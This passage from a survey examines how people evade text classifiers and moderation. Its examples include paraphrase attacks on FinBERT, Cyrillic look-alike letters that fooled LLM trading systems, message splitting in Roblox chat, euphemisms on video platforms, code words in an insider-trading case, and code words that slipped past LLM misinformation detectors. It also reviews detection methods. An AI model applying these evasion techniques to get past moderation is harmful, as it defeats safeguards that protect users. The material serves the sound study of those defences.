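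Small changes of wording do push models across such boundaries. *perturber* (2026) describes a program that makes minor edits to multiple-choice questions, such as doubling a space or swapping easily confused words. The word swaps changed about fifty of each tested model's answers but had almost no effect on accuracy, because they corrected roughly as many answers as they spoiled. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a medical model that answers questions about images. Rephrasing changed 74% of the model's predictions on one dataset, although the model was 78.7% accurate. Nobody was trying to evade the models in either case, but accuracy was a poor guide to stability in both, as it was with the early spam filters.

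### Trigger words in a semantic model

Both rules in the two-number example classify the blunt promotion and the weather post correctly. The first rule adds the two numbers, giving 7 for the promotion and 1 for the weather post, on either side of the threshold of 5. The second rule subtracts the first number from the second, giving 1 and −7. Training a classifier only on blunt promotions and innocent posts therefore doesn't favor the rule that would also catch the neutral message. The classifier may come to depend on words like "buy" and "triples" even though its embeddings contain enough information to do better.

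*Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* tested for this dependence by changing the meaning of sentences from financial news while keeping nearly all of their words. An AI agent replaced key terms with their opposites, such as "profit" with "loss" or "revenue" with "cost", and left names and figures unchanged. FinBERT kept its label for 90.85% of the 317 altered sentences.

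The study calls this figure an attack success rate, but it counts an attack as successful when the classifier's verdict stays the same, whereas a rewording attack normally succeeds when the verdict changes. A classifier that labelled every text "positive" would have a 100% attack success rate by the study's measure and 0% by the usual one.

FinBERT labelled a sentence about a rise in Neste Oil's operating profit as positive, and kept that label when the sentence was changed to describe a rise in operating cost. It did switch from positive to negative when Marimekko's growing operating profit was changed to a growing operating loss. The study suggests that verbs such as "rose" and "dropped", together with the figures, usually outweigh the noun for what rose or dropped. It rules out the possibility that the substitutions disrupted the model by changing the number of tokens, because the label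 stayed the same in 90.82% of the pairs with equal token counts and in 91.67% of the rest. But the study did not measure how much attention FinBERT gave to the altered words, so its explanation remains a hypothesis.

The results by label also count against the study's suggestion that FinBERT relies on positive keywords in particular. The label stayed the same for 94% of the sentences first labelled negative and 89.67% of those first labelled positive. More positive than negative labels stayed the same only because there were more positive sentences.

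The overall figure may be too high, because the study reports no human labels for the altered sentences. A rise in operating cost is usually bad news, but some readers might call it neutral, and a few of the altered sentences may not have reversed their meaning. The study also tested only FinBERT, a 2019 model with 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Still, even a much lower figure would be a problem for the argument that semantic models resist rewording. If "rose" is enough to make FinBERT label a sentence positive, an evader may need only to avoid such words.

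### When two models disagree about distance

Researchers who test rewording attacks often use an embedding model separate from the classifier under attack to check that the meaning has survived. They count a rewording as faithful if the original and reworded texts have similar embeddings in this reference model. The classifier, or target model, has its own embeddings, which may be far apart for the same two texts.

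Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, calculate how large this disagreement can be. They describe a small change of wording by a list of numbers u, each saying how far the text moves in one direction of rewording. Real texts change in jumps, so this is an approximation. A matrix J_P converts u into the resulting movement of the embedding in the reference model, and a matrix J_M does the same for the target model. With B = J_PᵀJ_P and A = J_MᵀJ_M, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, uᵀBu is the squared distance moved in the reference model and uᵀAu is the squared distance moved in the target. The largest possible ratio of the two is

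λ = max (uᵀAu) ÷ (uᵀBu), over all u other than zero.

The ratio is a generalised Rayleigh quotient, and its maximum λ is the largest generalised eigenvalue of A and B. λ is finite only if every direction of rewording that moves the target embedding also moves the reference embedding. If an evader may move a text by up to a small distance η in the reference model, the text can move by at most about η√λ in the target model.

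In an invented example, a text can be reworded in two directions, by replacing explicit words with neutral ones or by changing the word order. The reference model moves by one unit for each unit of either change. The target moves by ten units for each unit of the first change and by one for each unit of the second. The matrix B then has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), A has rows (100, 0) and (0, 1), and the quotient is (100u₁² + u₂²) ÷ (u₁² + u₂²).

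| Change of wording | u | Distance in reference model | Distance in target model | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words only | (0.05, 0) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Word order only | (0, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Some of each | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 37 |

The largest eigenvalue is 100, and the quotient compares squared distances, so the target distance can be up to ten times the reference distance. All three rewordings have a cosine similarity of about 0.999 with the original in the reference model, so a check based on that model could not distinguish them.

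A large movement changes the verdict only if it goes toward the decision boundary. Let w be the final layer's weights, scaled to length 1, and γ the margin. For small changes, a rewording within distance η can change the verdict if

η√Σ > γ, where Σ = wᵀJ_M B⁻¹J_Mᵀw

and B⁻¹ is the inverse of B. Σ measures the squared movement that counts toward the score, and it is never larger than λ. If the invented classifier's score depends only on the first direction in the target, Σ is 100, and an evader with η = 0.05 can cross a margin of 0.3. If it depends only on the second, Σ is 1 and the same evader moves the score by at most 0.05.

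Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari checked the theory on FinBERT, with a small Sentence-BERT model as the reference. They used 190 financial sentences that FinBERT had labelled correctly and on which all human annotators agreed. They estimated the matrices by two methods. The first slightly blended the input tokens, and the second used up to 40 machine-written paraphrases of each sentence. For the typical sentence, λ was about 110 times as large as Σ by the first method and 30 times by the second. Most of the worst-case movement in FinBERT's embeddings therefore had little effect on its classifications.

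The quantity γ ÷ √Σ estimates how far a text must move in the reference model before its label changes, and it ranked sentences well by how easy they were to attack. When one sentence had a label-changing paraphrase within the typical distance and another did not, it identified the more vulnerable sentence 91% of the time. Its rank correlation with the smallest distance at which a label actually changed was 0.58.

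The theory greatly overestimated how many attacks would succeed. It predicted that paraphrasing could flip FinBERT's label for up to 97% of the sentences, but searching all the available paraphrases flipped at most 39%. One reason is that the theory assumes FinBERT's score keeps changing at its initial rate, when in practice the change levels off. Another is that a few dozen paraphrases cover few of the possible directions. The search flipped about 11% of the sentences with four paraphrases each, and about 31% with 25. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, because other paraphrases might still work.

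The check also used closeness in the reference model to test whether the meaning had stayed the same. The study drug example shows that such a test can fail badly, so some of FinBERT's changed labels may have been correct because the meaning had changed.

### Meanings that are not in the text

Better embeddings could narrow all of these gaps, but they cannot capture a private meaning that appears in neither the text nor the training data. A trained model calculates an embedding only from the text and its learned weights. Suppose a member of the group that uses "the weather in Lisbon" as code for a token posts "The weather in Lisbon looks good today", and a tourist posts the same sentence. Both posts get the same embedding, so the classifier must flag both or neither.

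To distinguish the group's coded use of the sentence from the tourist's ordinary use, the model would need context beyond the sentence, such as an earlier message in which the group explained the code. Training on labelled examples of the code could lead the model to flag the phrase, but given only the sentence, it would then flag the tourist's message as well.

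## How people disguise messages: misspellings, euphemisms and code words

Readers need far less shared knowledge to understand a misspelling than a private code. Anyone who can read "profit" can also read "pr0fit", with a zero in place of the o. A keyword list that contains only "profit" misses the misspelled version. A semantic model doesn't depend on an exact match, but the misspelling still damages its input at the first step, when the model splits the text into tokens.

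FinBERT's tokenizer splits a word by cutting off the longest vocabulary entry that matches its start, then repeating the search on the rest. It keeps "profit" whole because the vocabulary contains it, but splits "pr0fit" into shorter pieces, perhaps "pr", "0" and "fit", and the model looks up a separate vector for each. The model learned its vector for "profit" from many sentences about earnings, but its vector for a final "fit" from whatever other words the tokenizer has split that way, such as "misfit" or "retrofit".

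A model's attention layers can often use the surrounding words to work out what a misspelled word means. In "pr0fit rose by 10% in the third quarter", the other words make it clear that the sentence is about a company's results. A model trained on enough internet text may also have learned that a zero often stands for an o.

Look-alike characters break words up in the same way, but readers can't see the change. Unicode assigns each character a number. The Latin capital A is 65, while the identical-looking Cyrillic capital is 1,040, so swapping one for the other gives the tokenizer a different word.

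### Company names that a trading program could not read

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, measured what such characters could cost a program that trades on the news. They simulated a trading system for ten large US stocks. One part forecast prices from past prices, and another used a language model to decide which stock a headline was about and how positive it sounded. Between February 2024 and April 2025, the system returned 19.22% on $1 million, compared with 7.9% for a version that ignored the news.

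The researchers then took one company's headlines from a single day and replaced Latin letters in the company's name with Cyrillic ones. They repeated the simulation for every stock and every day with headlines. With FinBERT as the language model, the system failed to match 5,957 of the 6,012 altered headlines (99.1%) to the right stock. It had also failed on about 10% of the headlines before they were altered, but the failure rate is still about 99% when those are excluded.

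Altering one day's headlines lowered the 14-month return by an average of 3.67 percentage points, or $36,700. The largest drop came from altering Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024, which lowered the return by 17.7 points to about 1.5%. Altering Nvidia's headlines one day later raised the return by 4.58 points.

Luck explains much of that range. Both days fell early in the simulation, when one changed trade could affect the money available for every later trade. In the same study, a different attack that added invisible bad news to headlines had its worst result on the same stock and day, with the same loss of 17.7 points. The average is therefore a better guide than the extremes, though it comes from one simulated system.

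The altered letters stopped the system from recognising names but hardly affected its tone scores. Of the nine headlines about Nvidia on 1 August 2024, the system matched eight to the company before the change and none afterwards. FinBERT's tone scores, which run from −1 to 1, moved by at most 0.22, and no headline switched between positive and negative. A spelling disguise does the most damage when it hides a word that can't be inferred from context. "Shares surge 13%" is good news for any company, but those words don't identify which one.

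Rizvani and colleagues also tried nine other language models. The table shows the share of headlines that each of seven of the ten models matched to the right stock.

| Model | Original headlines | Headlines with look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% |
| o3 Pro | 95.0% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.3% | 12.1% |
| FinLLaMA | 90.9% | 11.2% |
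| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% |

The researchers attribute the result for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, to its ability to recognise and correct for the Cyrillic characters. That doesn't explain why o3 Pro, a version of o3 that spends longer on each answer, did so much worse. The three models built for finance, including FinGPT, were among the most vulnerable, even though two of them had earned the highest returns on unaltered news.

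The trading losses for the other nine models need more caution than FinBERT's. For each of them, the reported share of days on which the attack had an effect equals, to one decimal place, the drop in headline matching. If the researchers had simulated each day separately, the two figures would be very unlikely to match for all nine models, because many days have several headlines.

An attacker would have to alter a headline before it reached the trading system, for instance while writing it. Rizvani and colleagues asked 27 finance practitioners whether manipulated news could mislead a language model into a bad trade. Fifteen called this somewhat realistic and nine very realistic. None of the four popular web-scraping tools they examined standardised look-alike characters by default. However, a simple program that turned the Cyrillic letters back into Latin ones stopped this attack.

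### Splitting and retrying in Roblox chat

An evader can also split a message without changing any of its words. The small lexicon described earlier gives "Buy this token now, before the price triples" a score of 4, above its threshold of 3. If the evader sends "Buy this token now" and "before the price triples" as two messages, they score 2.5 and 1.5, and both pass. Readers see the two messages in sequence and need no special knowledge to combine them.

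Kaushik and colleagues found that splitting was the most common disguise in the Roblox chat they reviewed. They recorded about two million messages from 105,214 players in four games. Roblox's filter, which replaces blocked words with hash signs, had masked words in 88,273 of the messages, or about 4%. To study evasion, the researchers read 12,612 messages by 94 players who each had at least seven messages with masked words.

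These players also respelled words, swapped letters for similar-looking digits or symbols, rearranged sentences and shortened insults to a few letters. The study calls the shortened insults code words, but they are closer to misspellings than to a private code, because a stranger can usually guess them from context.

The hash signs show Roblox players which words the filter caught, so they can change just those. A promoter whose post disappears, by contrast, learns only that something in it was unacceptable. Some Roblox players tried one variant after another, and one commented on the filter's behaviour while doing so.

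The study doesn't give a rate for each technique. It also couldn't measure how often evasion fails, because the recordings don't contain the words behind the hash signs. The researchers chose players the filter had already caught repeatedly, so the results don't show how common evasion is among players in general.

Kaushik and colleagues recommend using approximate string matching, with regularly updated lists of slang, for spelling variants, and language models for harder cases such as grooming. They suggest that string matching might detect the variants better and more cheaply, but they did not test this. They did test OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 2,000 whole conversations that they had labelled by hand. It caught 71.43% of the unsafe conversations, and only 31.39% of those it flagged were unsafe. The model could see 50 messages at a time, so the misses are unlikely to be due only to users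 splitting text across messages.

### Harmless captions on Douyin and Kwai

In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for euphemisms and other disguises on Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese short-video platforms. They labelled 1,755 videos by hand as potentially harmful to teenagers, in categories such as dangerous stunts, violence and smoking.

The researchers found what they call semantic camouflage in 11.05% of these videos, or about 194. Some creators, for example, labelled dangerous stunts "Legal Channel". The category also includes irony and positive framing, so euphemisms and code words appeared in at most 11.05% of the videos. Creators used noise injection, the study's term for adding irrelevant slogans, large numbers of emoji or visual effects, in 23.36% of the videos. The spammers in Lowd and Meek's study similarly padded their messages with innocent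 words.

These percentages describe harmful videos that were still online when the researchers looked. If the platforms had already removed many undisguised videos, disguise would be less common among all harmful uploads than in this sample.

According to Zhou and colleagues, the platforms often removed undisguised videos within a month, and disguised ones were significantly more likely to last. The advantage seems to have been small on Kwai, where 95.90% of the harmful videos collected in December 2025, disguised or not, were still online a month later. If those videos used disguises as often as the hand-labelled ones did, at least 65.6% had no disguise. Even if Kwai removed only undisguised videos, about 94% of the undisguised ones survived the month. The same calculation for Douyin gives about 75%, so most creators on either platform could have kept their videos up for a month without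 disguising anything.

A video's images can also reveal harmful content that a mild caption disguises. Zhou and colleagues trained a BERT-based classifier on text alone, and it reached 78.57% accuracy. Another classifier, based on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, also received frames from the video and reached 94.29%. It wrongly flagged 3.43% of the harmless videos, compared with 24.57% for the text classifier. The two classifiers are also based on different models, and the study doesn't report results for disguised videos separately, so the improvement may have little to do with euphemisms.

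Training on examples mattered at least as much as the size of the model. The much smaller Qwen model, which had this training, caught 92% of the harmful videos, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which received written definitions of the harmful categories but no such training, caught 30.81%.

### "Flights" and "learning" in an insider-trading case

A US insider-trading case contains several alleged examples of code words. On 6 May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued 21 people in federal court. The SEC's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that between 2018 and 2024 lawyers took confidential information about roughly a dozen corporate deals from their firms, and that they and others passed it through friends, relatives and colleagues to people who traded on it. According to the complaint, many of the defendants worried about surveillance by law enforcement and used coded language.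 They allegedly sometimes called tips "flights" and used "learning" to mean passing on inside information, and some referred to the date of a deal as the date of a rabbi's surgery.

The case has not established these claims against most of the defendants. Four of the 21 had already pleaded guilty when the SEC sued, according to the law firm Mintz's analysis, *The Boston Insider Trading Prosecutions* (2026). Prosecutors have charged 30 people in a parallel criminal case. Their announcement, *Thirty Individuals Charged in Global Insider Trading Scheme Netting Tens of Millions* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts), notes that defendants are presumed innocent unless proven guilty. The chief executive of a Dubai company has pleaded guilty in the criminal case, according to Law360's *CEO Cops To Conspiracy In BigLaw Insider Trading Case*.

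One alleged exchange took place in July 2020, while Johnson & Johnson was negotiating to buy the drug company Momenta. The SEC alleges that a lawyer opened his firm's files on the deal, although he was not assigned to it. Two days later he messaged a friend that he was looking forward to "learning a bissel", Yiddish for "a little bit". After the companies announced the deal, a member of a WhatsApp group allegedly wrote that "the flight took off this morning", according to Securities Lawyer 101's *Securities Lawyers Gone Wild* (2026).

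Taken alone, the message about the flight would be hard for any of the three kinds of classifier to detect. It contains no trading words for a keyword list to match, its tone is neutral, and a semantic model would probably place it near messages about travel.

More of a code's meaning can be worked out from a longer conversation. In messages quoted by the prosecutors, two defendants allegedly discussed Amazon's planned purchase of the robot maker iRobot in June and July 2022. One asked how the rabbi was and whether he was still scheduled for surgery, and the other replied that they were waiting for the doctor to check whether it was still needed. The code could express a delay, but the traders also needed to know what to do with their shares, so the first man asked whether he should tell people to "pull out", mentioned "the current price" and later asked whether the deal had died.

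A keyword list with "deal" and "price" would match those later messages but also raise many false alarms. A semantic model given the whole conversation could also detect that a share price is out of place in a discussion of surgery. Both methods could work without information about the code, because the speakers had stopped relying on it.

The defendants allegedly used code words to mislead investigators, so the case is evidence that people turn to code words under surveillance. It doesn't measure how well any classifier handles them. Mintz thinks those who pleaded guilty earlier are probably giving evidence to the government. If so, they may have explained the code to investigators, whereas a program that searches for code words would have to infer it from the texts.

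### The trade-off between being understood and being detected

The formula given earlier for the evader's best choice, U(d) × (1 − D(d)), weighs the share of readers who understand a message against the chance that the detector flags it. Fillies and colleagues define these two quantities, for an amount of disguise d, as follows:

U(d) = average of S(x) × R(x)

D(d) = average of P(x)

Both averages are over the possible versions x of a message with that amount of disguise. S(x) is 1 if the version keeps the original meaning and 0 otherwise. R(x) is the share of readers who correctly infer the meaning, and P(x) is the probability that the detector flags the version.

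Fillies and colleagues expect both to fall along an S-shaped curve as the disguise increases:

U(d) ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

D(d) ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(d − δ)))

Here β is the amount of disguise at which half the readers lose the meaning, and δ is the amount at which the detector misses half the messages. The values α and k set how steeply the curves fall. Readers who share more background have a higher β.

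At the largest value of U(d) × (1 − D(d)), the derivative of its logarithm is zero, which gives

k × D(d) = α × (1 − U(d)).

At that point, a little more disguise would reduce readership and detection by the same proportion. If the two curves are equally steep, the best amount of disguise is halfway between β and δ.

Suppose the two curves are equally steep (α = k = 2), half of the readers lose the meaning at three altered words (β = 3), and the detector misses half of the messages at two. The evader's best choice is then 2.5 altered words, where 73% of readers understand and the detector misses 73% of the messages, for a score of 0.53. If the two thresholds are swapped, the best choice is still 2.5, but the score is only 0.07. With equally steep curves, the best choice is below β, as Fillies and colleagues expect, only if it takes more altered words to confuse half of the readers than to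 get half of the messages past the detector.

Among people who have all learned the same code, U(d) stays close to 1 however much of it they use, so their best choice is to use as much code as possible. Members of an insider-trading ring would be in this position, but each new recruit would have to learn the code.

Fillies and colleagues first checked that GPT-4o recognised all 20 of their sentences of COVID-19 misinformation. GPT-4o then picked the six words in each sentence that had most influenced its classification. A researcher disguised the sentences step by step, starting with the most influential word, until about half of the words were different. Disguising each of the 20 sentences in seven ways, at five levels each, produced 700 items.

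Seven language models then judged whether each item contained misinformation. In a separate test, the same models tried to restore the altered words, and a restoration counted only if it was at least 95% similar to the original. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini. The last column gives the highest value of U(d) × (1 − D(d)) for one to five altered words, calculated from the study's fitted curves.

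| Disguise | Altered words until the model misses half of the sentences | Altered words until it restores only half of them | Evader's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 | 0.09 |
| Respelling as another real word | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.35 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 | 0.28 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Respelling by sound | over 5 | over 5 | curve fits poorly |
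| Respelling as a non-word | over 5 | over 5 | curve fits poorly |

Code words reduced detection the most, and respellings that produced non-words reduced it the least. Fillies and colleagues point out that substitutions such as 3 for e follow well-known rules. Context also helped detection, since at least half of each sentence remained in plain words. Context doesn't help in this way when the company name in a headline is unreadable, which may be why spelling disguises worked so much better in the trading study.

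The scores in the last column reverse the order: code words look like a poor choice for an evader, and respelling a word as another real word looks like the best. But unlike the detection results, these scores depend on a language model's ability to restore the original almost exactly. As noted earlier, that standard can underestimate how well people understand a paraphrase, and it may also underestimate how well code words work among people who know them.

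### Newer models and the same code words

In the study's comparison of all seven models, it also took fewer code words than paraphrased words to make the other six miss half of the sentences.

| Model | Code words | Paraphrased words |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 2.6 | over 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7 | over 5 |
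| GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 | 4.4 |

The figure of 3.7 code words for GPT-4o-mini conflicts with the study's detailed results, which give 2.7 for the same model. Using the higher figure shrinks the gap between code words and paraphrase from 1.7 words to 0.7. The lower figure is probably right, because Fillies and colleagues report that 80% of the sentences escaped detection with four code words. A threshold of 2.7 predicts 87%, while a threshold of 3.7 with an equally steep curve would predict only about 61%.

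Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025, were among the newest models in the test. It took the fewest code words to make these two miss half of the sentences, although they were better than most of the others at restoring the original words. Fillies and colleagues conclude that models partly rely on different signals to detect misinformation and to recover meaning.

The instructions may have contributed to this. They told each model to judge only the statement itself, using general knowledge about COVID-19. If a code word replaces the key term in a false claim, the literal sentence may no longer make that claim, and a model following the instructions could reasonably pass it. Asking the models to decode each sentence before judging it might have given a different result.

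The test also contained no innocent sentences. A model that flagged every odd statement about the pandemic would have appeared to resist every disguise, so the higher thresholds of the small Llama and Ministral models may reflect a tendency to flag anything. With only 20 original sentences, all in English and on one topic, small differences between models mean little. The gap between code words and paraphrase is more reliable, because it appeared in all seven models.

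## How software finds euphemisms and code words

Someone who reads "the flight took off this morning" in a chat about shares can tell that "flight" has a hidden sense without knowing what it stands for. In *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021) separate detection, which is noticing that a word has a hidden sense, from identification, which is working out what it stands for. They use "euphemism" broadly, for any ordinary-sounding word with a secret meaning, including code words and drug slang. Moderators can use detection to find the messages they need to read. Identification helps them decide whether a message breaks a rule, which may depend on whether the word stands for heroin or a surprise party.

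### Filling in the blank

Zhu and colleagues start from a list of plain words that moderators care about, such as drug names. A euphemism for one of these words has to fit into the same sentences, so their program looks for words that do.

Suppose an office forum bans talk of coffee and tea, and staff start writing "ink" for coffee. The program collects the forum's sentences that mention coffee or tea and blanks out those words. One becomes "I need a strong cup of ___ before the meeting" and another "Why is ___ so hard to find?" A masked language model, which is trained to guess missing words, then proposes words for each blank. Zhu and colleagues used BERT and trained it further on posts from the forums they studied.

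For the first sentence, the model might propose "coffee", "tea", "ink", "water" and "soup". For the second it might propose "work", "love", "parking", "time" and "gold". The program keeps a sentence only if a target word is among the top five guesses, so it discards the second one as uninformative. It then gives each candidate word c the weight

w(c) = h(c, 1) + h(c, 2) + … + h(c, n),

where h(c, m) is the probability that the model assigns to c in the m-th of the n remaining sentences. If "ink" gets 0.08 in the sentence about the meeting and 0.12 in "The machine upstairs makes terrible ___", its weight is 0.20. "Water", with 0.03 and 0.02, ends up lower on the list of suspects. "Ink" scores well only because the model has seen how this forum uses it.

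To identify what "ink" means, the program blanks out the word wherever it appears. One classifier removes sentences unrelated to hot drinks, such as "The printer has run out of ___". A second classifier, trained on sentences with "coffee" or "tea" blanked out, assigns each remaining sentence to one of the two drinks. If it assigns 38 of 50 sentences to coffee, the program outputs "coffee" with a share of 76%. No one has to label examples, because the original sentences supply the answers for training.

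Zhu and colleagues tested the program on three collections of posts and checked its answers against published slang lists.

| Topic | Posts | Correct in top 10 suspects | Correct in top 100 | Best earlier method, top 10 | Right meaning ranked first | Right meaning by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 1,271,907 | 50% | 36% | 30% | 20% | 3% |
| Weapons | 310,898 | 40% | 20% | 30% | 33% | 11% |
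| Sexuality | 2,894,869 | 70% | 19% | 40% | 32% | 8% |

Several of the earlier methods gave each word a single embedding, so the many uses of "ice" for frozen water obscured its use for methamphetamine. The detection scores are probably somewhat too low, because the slang lists were incomplete. The researchers examined ten highly ranked "errors" in the drug data and judged only five to be real errors. They could not measure recall, because nobody knew which of the listed words the posts used in a hidden sense.

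The program did poorly on racial slurs, which people use less precisely than drug names. It is also unclear how well it would work against people trying to avoid detection. On a drug forum, "pot" may be the normal word for marijuana, so the posts were not necessarily attempts to get past a moderator. Zhu and colleagues expect some resistance to evasion, because an evader would have to disguise the rest of the sentence too and might confuse the intended readers, but they had no data to test this.

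### Comparing two communities

An earlier approach needs no target words. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Reading Thieves' Cant*, looked for words whose neighbouring words differ between communities. In ordinary conversation, "popcorn" appears near "eat" and "chocolate". On Silk Road, an online drug market, it could mean marijuana and appeared near words such as "buds". A model that learns a word's embedding from its neighbours will therefore learn different embeddings for "popcorn" from the two sources.

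The two embeddings are comparable only if they come from the same model. Training starts from random numbers, so separate runs produce different embeddings. When Yuan and colleagues trained a standard model twice on the same Wikipedia text, the two embeddings of a word had an average cosine similarity of only 0.49. They solved this with Cantreader, a single network that has a separate input for each community's version of a word but shares everything else. On two identical texts, the average similarity was 0.98. When they planted five artificial code words in one of the texts, the similarity for those words fell to between 0.45 and 0.67.

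A word's neighbours can also change for innocent reasons. On Reddit, "damage" mostly comes up in discussions of computer games, so its ordinary use on Silk Road looks suspicious by comparison. Cantreader therefore also compares Reddit with Wikipedia and ignores words whose use on Reddit is unusual. Yuan and colleagues present "popcorn" as a successful detection, with a similarity of 0.256 between Silk Road and Reddit and 0.474 between Reddit and Wikipedia. But a word counts as a code word only if its similarity between Silk Road and Reddit falls below a cut-off, and the highest cut-off they list for this comparison is 0.214. The example may come from a different training run.

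Cantreader reported 3,462 code words from four criminal forums. It found 598 of 774 known code words, a recall of 77%, and 182 of 200 randomly chosen new finds were correct, a precision of 91%. It assigned each word a category rather than a specific meaning, such as "illegal drug" instead of "heroin" for "horse". *Towards Dark Jargon Interpretation in Underground Forums* (2020) matched code words with specific plain words.

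Zhu and colleagues later could not reproduce Cantreader's performance, even after contacting its developers several times. In their drug data, none of its top ten suspected terms was correct, and only ten of its top 100 were.

### Judging each use of a word

A list of suspicious words doesn't show whether a post that mentions "ice" is about the drug. *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (Song, Jang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether programs could tell when a word referred to a drug in a particular sentence. Annotators labeled the drug words in 1,000 sentences from Reddit and 1,000 from the Silk Road forum, none of which contained common plain drug names.

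| Method | Reddit: precision | Reddit: recall | Silk Road: precision | Silk Road: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantreader | 78% | 19% | 72% | 23% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 59% | 26% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43% | 79% | 39% | 79% |
| JEDIS | 67% | 62% | 58% | 69% |

The first two methods flag every use of a word on their lists, and those lists missed most of the slang. Zhu and colleagues' program can propose only words in BERT's vocabulary, which lacks "valium" and "meth". Cantreader mistook misspellings such as "niceeeeee" for code words.

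JEDIS, Song and colleagues' own program, learns from sentences that contain any of 46 plain drug names. It hides the name during training, so the classification has to depend mostly on context. A second component uses the word itself but has at most a tenth of the weight. This design makes it harder for the program to rely on trigger words. But some contexts fit almost any word, such as "Oh boy do I love ___", which could end with "ketamine" or "Fridays".

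When Song and colleagues trained JEDIS only on sentences that passed Zhu and colleagues' filter, which removes uninformative sentences, its recall on Reddit fell to 28%, compared with 62% for an equally large random sample. Removing vague contexts helps a program compile a list of suspected code words, but a program that judges real messages also has to handle vague ones.

### Coded restaurant reviews

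Some Chinese-speaking customers hide complaints in online reviews so that the business owner won't understand them. One review said "Newspaper eat", a literal translation of *bao chi*, which is what *bu hao chi* ("not tasty") sounds like when spoken quickly. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, built a benchmark of 7,744 Chinese Google Maps reviews, 900 of which contain coded language, and sorted the codes into seven classes. The last column shows how well DeepSeek-V3.2 recognised each class.

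| Class | How it works | Reviews | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous homophone | A real phrase that sounds like the intended one, such as "fried chicken" for "super" | 333 | 0.47 |
| Non-lexical homophone | Characters that sound right but form no real phrase | 292 | 0.59 |
| Phonetic substitution | Letters or phonetic symbols in place of characters | 200 | 0.51 |
| Emoji substitution | An emoji with a meaning other than its usual one | 48 | 0.42 |
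| Cipher | Text with no clear literal meaning | 47 | 0.74 |
| Orthographic substitution | Characters that look like the intended ones | 34 | 0.48 |
| Cross-lingual phonetic encoding | Sound play across languages, such as "Newspaper eat" | 7 | 0.40 |

Most of these codes depend on sound, so a fluent speaker can often work them out. Many are not meant to hide anything. The most common one, which appears 102 times, replaces a grammatical particle with the character for "drip" to sound cute.

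Wan and colleagues asked five models whether each review contained coded language. In a separate test, the models predicted each reviewer's star rating, first from the coded review and then from a version with the codes replaced by their meanings. The error in these predictions is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Rating error, coded | Rating error, decoded |
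|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 1.90 | 1.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 1.30 | 0.89 |

Decoding helped GPT-5-mini and the two small models, so they had missed some of the hidden meaning. It made almost no difference to DeepSeek or Gemini. DeepSeek had probably understood many of the codes already, because its error rose to 1.16 when the researchers blanked them out. Gemini's error rose only to 0.73, which suggests it could mostly infer the rating from the rest of the review.

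The detection scores may overstate the models' ability, because the prompt gave examples of coded words, some of which also appear in the reviews. Firoozfar and colleagues tested newer models on 800 of the same reviews, using instructions they had not adapted to Chinese. Their published averages imply that GPT-5.4 caught about 17% of the coded reviews with basic instructions and about 42% when the prompt also described their eleven mechanisms. Adding the descriptions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall from about 53% to 79%, but also raised its false positive rate from about 10% to 17%.

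On the researchers' own set of 2,000 English posts, 44.8% of which contained coded language, GPT-5.4 reached 84% accuracy with the descriptions. Flagging nothing would have given 55%. Two classifiers that used word or character counts reached only 68%, in a test where posts with the same source keyword never appeared in both the training and test sets. This is direct evidence that semantic models detect coded language better than surface features do. GPT-5.4 was worse at locating the coded words, with an F1 of 0.66 compared with 0.84 for classifying whole posts.

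### New codes and private chats

A program that learns a word's meaning from the words around it needs many examples of that word. Cantreader ignores any word with fewer than 20 distinct contexts in either community. Of the 184 different codes in the Chinese benchmark, 111 appeared only once.

A large language model can also draw on what it learned elsewhere. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) simulated new slang by replacing words in 160 tweets, half of them about opioids, with the names of Pokémon characters. GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still recognised an average of 58.7% of the opioid tweets, with an average precision of 98.1%. That is impressive for words with no known drug meaning, but the rest of each tweet was unchanged and could still contain clues, such as a mention of an overdose,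 that evaders can also disguise.

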